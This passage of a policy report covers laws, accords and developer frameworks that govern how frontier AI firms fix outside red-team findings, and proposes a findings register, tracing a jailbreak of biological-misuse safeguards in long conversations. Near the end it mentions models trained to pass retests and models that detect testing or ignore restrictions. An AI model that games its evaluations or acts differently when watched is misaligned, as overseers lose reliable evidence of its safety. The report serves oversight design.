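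Federal rules could eventually replace parts of the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate any federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict on incident reports, risk mitigation or audits. A developer could then comply with those instead. The White House accord doesn't seem to qualify because its commitments are voluntary, but federal guidance based on it might.

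### The EU's power to order a repair

The EU AI Act contains the strongest duty to fix. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must test the models adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. A developer couldn't avoid the duty to mitigate by promising less in its own framework.

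The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

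The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it decides whether to use them. A finding by an outside tester doesn't trigger a deadline. The Commission was slow to fine X under the Digital Services Act, and it could be just as slow to use these powers.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They send the AI Office a report on each model, including the outside evaluators' reports where available. The AI Office can therefore read evaluators' criticism in their own words, which California's law doesn't ensure.

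If a signatory judges a model's systemic risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access to the model. This makes release depend on the repair, at the time when a developer most wants permission to proceed. But the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. In the example, it could accept the weakness in long conversations and release the model, although it would have to justify that decision to the AI Office.

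The code is more demanding after an incident. A signatory must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and say what it has done or intends to do in response. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. OpenAI's public repair plan for the Hugging Face intrusion had no such schedule. Under the code, however, the public sees only summaries of the developer's framework and model reports, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

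### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The White House accord asks for fixes more directly than the state laws do, but it has no penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
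- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes identified problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes identified problems.

In the example, the internal team would have to follow up the broken safeguard, and the board committee would have to make sure someone repaired it. This chain of responsibility is sensible, but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

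The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee's first review is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" hold it by the same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

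Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hires its auditor on the last day of December could hold its board meeting a month later, before the auditor has found anything. The published dates also include no deadline for fixing what the auditor finds.

The accord doesn't define who may audit or what counts as independent. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might accept a narrow scope or review controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter standards would probably benefit her business. But the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors independently supports her concern, since the accord lets AI companies choose and pay their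 own auditors.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress did so, the duty to fix identified problems would be one of the most valuable measures to keep.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

California's law makes developers' frameworks enforceable, so their wording matters. The main published policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic cover who makes decisions about risk in more detail than how the company handles an outsider's finding.

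The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and can consult outside experts. The group then advises the chief executive, or someone he designates, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

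The tester's finding could therefore reach someone with the power to stop a release. But the framework doesn't require a reply to the tester, and no set event, such as a finding staying open for 90 days, triggers its board review. OpenAI did more than this for METR in the gpt-oss review, where it listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained some of its refusals.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptably low. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. A serious outside finding ought to weaken the safety case, and the company may have to add safeguards to restore it. This is a reasonable way to handle a flaw found before release. After release, the company can update its safeguards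 and the safety case, but the framework sets no fixed timetable for repairing a flaw that an outsider reports.

Anthropic relies more on publicity. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits it to having outside experts review some of its risk reports. These reviewers see a complete or lightly redacted report and publish their assessment, so an objection can stay on the public record even if Anthropic disagrees with it. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to adopt the reviewers' recommendations.

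The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was more specific about internal findings. Anthropic promised that if a staff member reported a breach of the policy and the report proved right, it would take proportionate corrective action and document it. The official in charge of the policy would tell the board about serious cases. The promise covered breaches of the policy, so a newly discovered weakness in a model wouldn't necessarily have qualified.

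Enforcement also depends on which document contains a promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California can most easily enforce what is in the compliance framework. A company could put its ambitious promises about outside review in a voluntary policy and its cautious ones in the compliance framework.

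### Flexible or binding duties

The industry's main argument for flexible duties is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point about Congress, saying technological progress had helped make an earlier set of legislative proposals "obsolete". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, went further, writing that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026). Trump has added that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them.

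METR and the government institutes have found real problems in these models despite their complexity, so complexity is a weak reason to avoid outside inspection. It is a better reason to be careful with deadlines. A developer with 30 days to resolve a finding might block the tester's exact prompts and leave the wider weakness in place. Some findings are also wrong, and some repairs make a model worse at legitimate work. Desai also warns that smaller companies might be unable to afford an audit system designed for the largest ones.

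The industry doesn't oppose all binding rules. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But that approach consists mostly of disclosure and incident reports, which burden a developer much less than having to delay a model until it has fixed the problem found.

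Critics reply that companies can't be trusted to police themselves while they are racing each other. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that the risks will fall only with "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race itself. A New York Times report published the day the companies signed the accord gives his argument some support. According to Duball, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. The testing then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to company emails the newspaper saw.

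This is evidence against relying on goodwill, but SB 53, a binding law that mainly requires disclosure, was already in force and didn't prevent the intrusion either. The critics therefore have a stronger case for requiring developers to act on known problems than for requiring them to publish more.

Lawsuits could partly fill the gap. California has asked a court to order safeguards at OpenAI, and the company also faces a class action over the intrusion. In such cases, if a developer ignored a written finding, that finding could help plaintiffs show that the developer knew about the danger. That gives developers a reason to fix what testers report, but also to discourage testers from writing it down. A law that requires companies to keep records of findings would make it harder to keep them out of writing.

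A binding duty can also leave the choice of fix to the developer's engineers. An AI law could borrow from the FDIC's rule on overdue bank findings and require a developer to decide by a fixed date what to do about a serious finding and to give the regulator its reasons.

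## A findings register for an AI developer

The six developers that signed the White House accord have agreed that a board committee will make sure they fix identified problems. To do this, each committee needs a list of the problems that shows what the company has done about each one and who has checked. *Red-teaming* without such follow-up is "merely a performative exercise", according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

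Two published proposals for auditing AI developers cover parts of the design of this list, or findings register. The experience of other industries suggests most of the rest.

### Two proposals for auditing developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims and practices. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper's costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

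| Level | Length | What auditors get | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Deeper access to key systems, test logs, decision records and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
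| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing.

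An auditor's level of access also limits what they can learn about a fix. An AAL-1 auditor could repeat an attack on a public model, but would probably need the internal records and interviews of AAL-2 to discover that the same flaw remained in a research model, or that the company had released a model despite a serious open finding.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. They favor a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. Insiders know the systems and can follow a repair for months, while outsiders add expertise and credibility.

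In their sample finding, a company deletes incident logs too soon for anyone to investigate properly. The finding includes a risk rating, the impact, a recommendation, management's response, a due date and an owner. Auditors would need evidence before closing it.

### What an entry records

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an outside red team tells a developer that Model A's safeguards against biological misuse fail in long conversations. Of the team's 60 attacks, 18 worked.

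The entry needs to specify exactly where the flaw exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or another company's product, to repair a flaw. Most of the systems' forms have a field for only the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

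The entry should also specify how the verifier will test the fix. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in businesses' teams of AI agents, describes a useful precedent in which, after a repair, an automated auditor examined 100 cases that didn't overlap with the original ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for success before anyone knows the results.

The table shows the entry on March 12 and where the idea for each field comes from.

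| Field | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Safeguards against biological misuse fail in long conversations (18 of 60 attacks worked) | Gomez and colleagues |
| Severity | High, as rated by the red team | Gomez and colleagues; letting the finder decide is an inference |
| Models affected | Model A, in the app and in other companies' products; internal models not yet tested | Longpre and colleagues |
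| Owner | Head of safeguards | Gomez and colleagues |
| Due date | Stopgap by March 12, full fix by May 30 | Gomez and colleagues; the separate stopgap date is inferred from boiler shutdowns in Bangladesh |
| Planned fix and its strength | Retrain the content filter on the 60 attacks (weak) | Inferred from hospitals' ranking of fixes |
| Verifier | The red team | Inferred from false claims of repair at the IRS and in Bangladesh |
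| Retest result | None yet. The fix passes if no more than 2 of 300 new attacks work | Brundage and colleagues; *EAIR* |
| Status | Open, with a stopgap in place | Inferred from Bangladesh's factory plans |

The developer should be able to dispute the severity rating, but not lower it alone. Desai warns that a developer may push an evaluator to narrow a serious finding. If the developer and evaluator can't agree, the register could show both ratings until someone independent decides.

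The status field needs separate labels for a fix the developer has reported and one the verifier has confirmed. A third label, "risk accepted", would cover flaws the developer has decided to tolerate, and the entry would name whoever made the decision. If the developer refuses a retest, the finding should stay open. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company denies them access without good reason.

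### One finding over six months

The stopgap in the example is a limit on the length of conversations about biology. It protects the public but annoys legitimate users, so the developer wants to remove it. The red team therefore tests the repair with the limit switched off.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The red team reports the finding | Open |
| March 12 | The developer introduces the stopgap | Open, stopgap in place |
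| May 14 | The developer reports that it has retrained the filter | Fix reported |
| May 24 | None of the 60 original attacks work, but 12 of 60 new ones do (20%) | Open, retest failed |
| May 30 | The due date passes, and the finding goes to the board committee | Open, overdue |
| June 19 | The developer releases Model B with the same filter and stopgap, and adds it to the entry | Open, overdue |
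| June 25 | Of 60 new attacks on Model B, 9 work (15%) | Open, overdue |
| July 30 | The developer retires Model A | Open, overdue |
| August 20 | The developer reports a second fix, a filter that reads the whole conversation | Fix reported |
| September 3 | Of 300 new attacks on Model B, 2 work (0.7%) | Fixed and verified |

The finding stays open for 186 days, 96 of them past the due date. Under looser rules, the developer could have closed it in May by saying the problem was fixed, or ten days later because the original attacks no longer worked. The developer could also have closed it in July, when it retired the only model named in the original report.

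The entry should also record how many attacks the retest used and how many succeeded, as well as the word "fixed", because even a verified fix may leave a small weakness. If a red team tries 60 new attacks and none work, the true success rate could still be about 5 percent. Two successes in 300 attacks are consistent with a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

### Findings that outlive a model

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. If findings lapse when a model is retired, a developer can clear its register by replacing its models on schedule. The NTSB closes some recommendations as "no longer applicable". That is reasonable when the hazard is gone, but a new AI model often has the same flaws as the one it replaces.

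Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that weaknesses carry over almost completely between small models that share the long first stage of training, and largely carry over even when that stage is repeated.

New models can also bring back problems that earlier ones had overcome. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested the security of code written by successive models. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never produced code with integer overflow, where a number is too big for the space set aside for it. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest rate among the newest models. Developers should therefore retest closed findings, as well as open ones, on each new model.

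Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's favorable conclusion should lapse when the system changes enough to undermine it. But if a finding is still open, the developer should assume that a successor system has the flaw until a retest shows otherwise.

This requires a definition of a model family. A narrow definition, such as one that covers only models with the same name, would let a developer avoid its findings by renaming the product. A safer definition would include any model that shares earlier training or safeguards with the affected one, or replaces it in a product. It should also cover internal models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a flagship product with few problems can miss a riskier research model or a version customized for one client.

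A developer with 200 closed findings and a new model every 110 days would need more than 600 retests a year to check every finding on every model. Software can run many of them automatically, and the developer could retest only a random sample of minor findings.

Some flaws also affect other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that organizations receiving a report don't share it with others by default, so the finder has to contact every affected developer. Their reporting tool can send one report to several developers. A register could record which other developers know about the flaw.

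A finding may reveal a danger nobody had considered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia's published framework 10 percent for how it incorporates red-team findings. It recommended that when testers discover a new risk, the company also reassess other risks the new one might affect.

### Who could force a fix

A register doesn't fix anything by itself. Gomez and colleagues point to the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented its risks but hadn't patched known software flaws that hackers exploited in 2017.

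| Measure | Who could impose it | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on release or internal use | The developer, or lawmakers | Downgrade the finding, call the release a "preview" or grant itself an exception |
| Escalation to the board | The developer or its board | Give directors a reassuring summary, or have them accept the risk every time |
| Contract terms | Large customers, government buyers and insurers | Sell to less demanding customers, or negotiate a narrow scope |
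| Regulator's order | The European Commission, or a US court at a state's request | Contest the order, or repair only the exact flaw it describes |

**Holds.** Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how a hold could work. They worry that AI now writes so much of developers' code that staff no longer understand it. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model learns, and question the people responsible for it, who couldn't use AI to answer.

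If the staff couldn't explain their work, they would have to stop developing it. The company would also have to pause any release that depended on it until auditors verified that the staff had fixed the problem. Staff could appeal. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

The same kind of hold could apply to a serious red-team finding. It should cover internal use too, since a hold on release alone wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.

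A hold can also backfire by keeping users on an older model that is no harder to attack. In the example, attacks worked slightly less often on Model B than on Model A, though 60 attempts are too few to be sure of the difference. A hold on a successor should therefore come with restrictions on the model already in use, like the limit on long conversations.

Auditors could check for secret exceptions. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite documented safety concerns, and confirming that the company released the same model version that it tested.

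Escalation to the board is easier to introduce because a developer can adopt it without a law or a customer requiring it. It needs a fixed trigger, which the Fed lacked at Silicon Valley Bank. For example, an overdue high-severity finding could go to the board committee automatically within a week. The committee would then have to decide within two weeks whether to stop using the model, restrict it or accept the risk in writing.

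The committee should receive the finder's own words along with management's summary. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the board get the full audit report.

**Customers and insurers.** The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. Schellman, Desai's firm, collects audit evidence for the certificates and says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios and quarterly retests. An insurer could go further by raising the premium or refusing to renew when a customer leaves a serious finding open for two quarters.

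An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to care whether fixes work, but if it also sells certificates, it has a reason to keep its customers happy. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to harm from AI products in use than to the more uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

They also suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. A buyer could add a deadline for fixing what the audit finds. These requirements would not affect developers that don't sell to governments, and a single buyer may have little power over a leading developer. The clothing brands in Bangladesh had more power because they acted together.

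A regulator's order is the hardest measure to ignore, but regulators have to learn about the problem, decide to act and often defend the decision in court. A register would give them dated evidence that the developer knew about the flaw and missed its own deadline. The most practical arrangement is for the developer to start with board escalation and holds, and for a regulator to step in when these fail.

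### What to publish

Developers could publish findings in four main ways:

| What the developer publishes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The full text at once | Outsiders can judge the problem and the response | Attackers learn about an unfixed flaw |
| The full text after a delay | Others can learn from the fix | It adds little pressure while the finding is open |
| The full text only if the fix is late | The developer can avoid embarrassment by fixing the flaw on time | Resolved findings stay secret, and publication may help attackers |
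| Counts by severity and age | They reveal almost nothing to attackers | Readers can't tell what the problems are |

In the example, publishing the full text on March 1 would have given attackers a working method 11 days before the stopgap. A rule like the one for audit firms is safer, but a limit of 90 days instead of twelve months would have required publication on May 30, when 20 percent of attacks still worked.

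The developer could safely have published counts of its findings throughout. On June 30, it might have reported 14 open high-severity findings, including five that were overdue and two that were more than 180 days old. Readers would have learned that repairs were late, but not that one of the overdue findings concerned biological misuse.

A combination would work better. The developer could publish counts every quarter. When a serious finding became overdue, it could also publish a short notice, like Project Zero's early announcements, listing the affected models, the general type of risk, the report date and the missed deadline. A fuller account could follow 90 days after the verified fix, on December 2 in the example.

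Some information should stay private even then:

- **Attack details**, including prompts and methods that might work on other models.
- **Personal data**, such as users' conversations and the names of junior staff. The owner's job title is enough.
- **Trade secrets**, such as training methods that competitors could copy.

Developers will be tempted to put embarrassing facts in the last category. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company publish a summary and the auditor attest that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. The age of a finding and the result of its retest are rarely trade secrets.

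### How outsiders could check the counts

A developer could make its numbers look better by deleting an old finding or changing its due date. Digital fingerprints, like those in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, would make this harder. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one word of the document changes the code. Brundage and colleagues suggest fingerprinting AI systems in a similar way.

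The developer could number the register's entries and publish a new fingerprint whenever an entry changed. It would add a long random string to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing likely wordings. The red team in the example would receive the entry and the string, calculate the fingerprint itself and confirm that its finding was in the public list with the right severity and date.

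Fingerprints can't reveal a finding that the developer never entered. An auditor would have to randomly sample internal test reports and incident records and check that each problem appeared in the register. If 10 percent of problems were missing from the register, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 2 percent were missing, the chance would be only 45 percent, so the auditor would need a larger sample to detect occasional omissions.

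The auditor should also retest a random sample of closed findings. It could then publish the share of sampled problems missing from the register and the share of retested fixes that failed, without revealing how to attack a model.

### Objections to a register

The most serious objection to a register is that it might make people less candid. Staff may avoid writing down a problem if the record starts a countdown to a board meeting or could become evidence in a lawsuit. Developers could also invite fewer outside testers, which is a real danger because most of the public reviews so far have been voluntary.

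Keeping the details private and letting people report anonymously would both reduce the problem. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow anonymous reports. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for testers who act in good faith and follow responsible disclosure practices. But if registers remain voluntary, the most open developers will look worse than those that record nothing. A legal duty to keep a register would remove that disadvantage.

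A developer might also fill the register with easy findings to raise its fix rate. Reporting high-severity findings separately would help, as would showing how many fixes were strong and how many findings the developer closed by accepting the risk. The developer should also publish the scope of its testing, as Sistany recommends for software companies.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year. Engineers' time and delayed releases would be a bigger burden, but a developer that intended to fix its problems would bear part of it anyway. Smaller developers could keep a simpler register and pay for outside checks only on serious findings.

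A shortage of qualified auditors would be harder to solve with money alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, and creating an accreditation programme. They note that many experts own shares in AI companies. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

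Until there are more auditors, outsiders could verify the serious fixes and leave most of the others to internal audit, though they would still need to check a sample of the internal team's work. A long queue for checks, like the one in Bangladesh, shouldn't lead a developer to relabel unchecked fixes as verified.

Finally, a developer might train its model to pass the retest without making it safer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' tests without permission. Auditors could also add distinctive markers to the tests to help detect later whether a model had been trained on them.

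This is hard to apply to a red-team finding, because engineers need examples of an attack to repair the flaw. The red team could give them some examples and keep others for the retest, as it effectively did by writing new attacks in May. Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to check that a repair fixes the root cause and doesn't just block specific prompts.

New attacks won't help if the model can detect that it is being tested, a problem METR raised in its reviews of Anthropic. So for a finding about a model's own behaviour, such as ignoring restrictions, the verifier should also check records of real use. If the behaviour continues there after the model passes its retest, the finding should be reopened.
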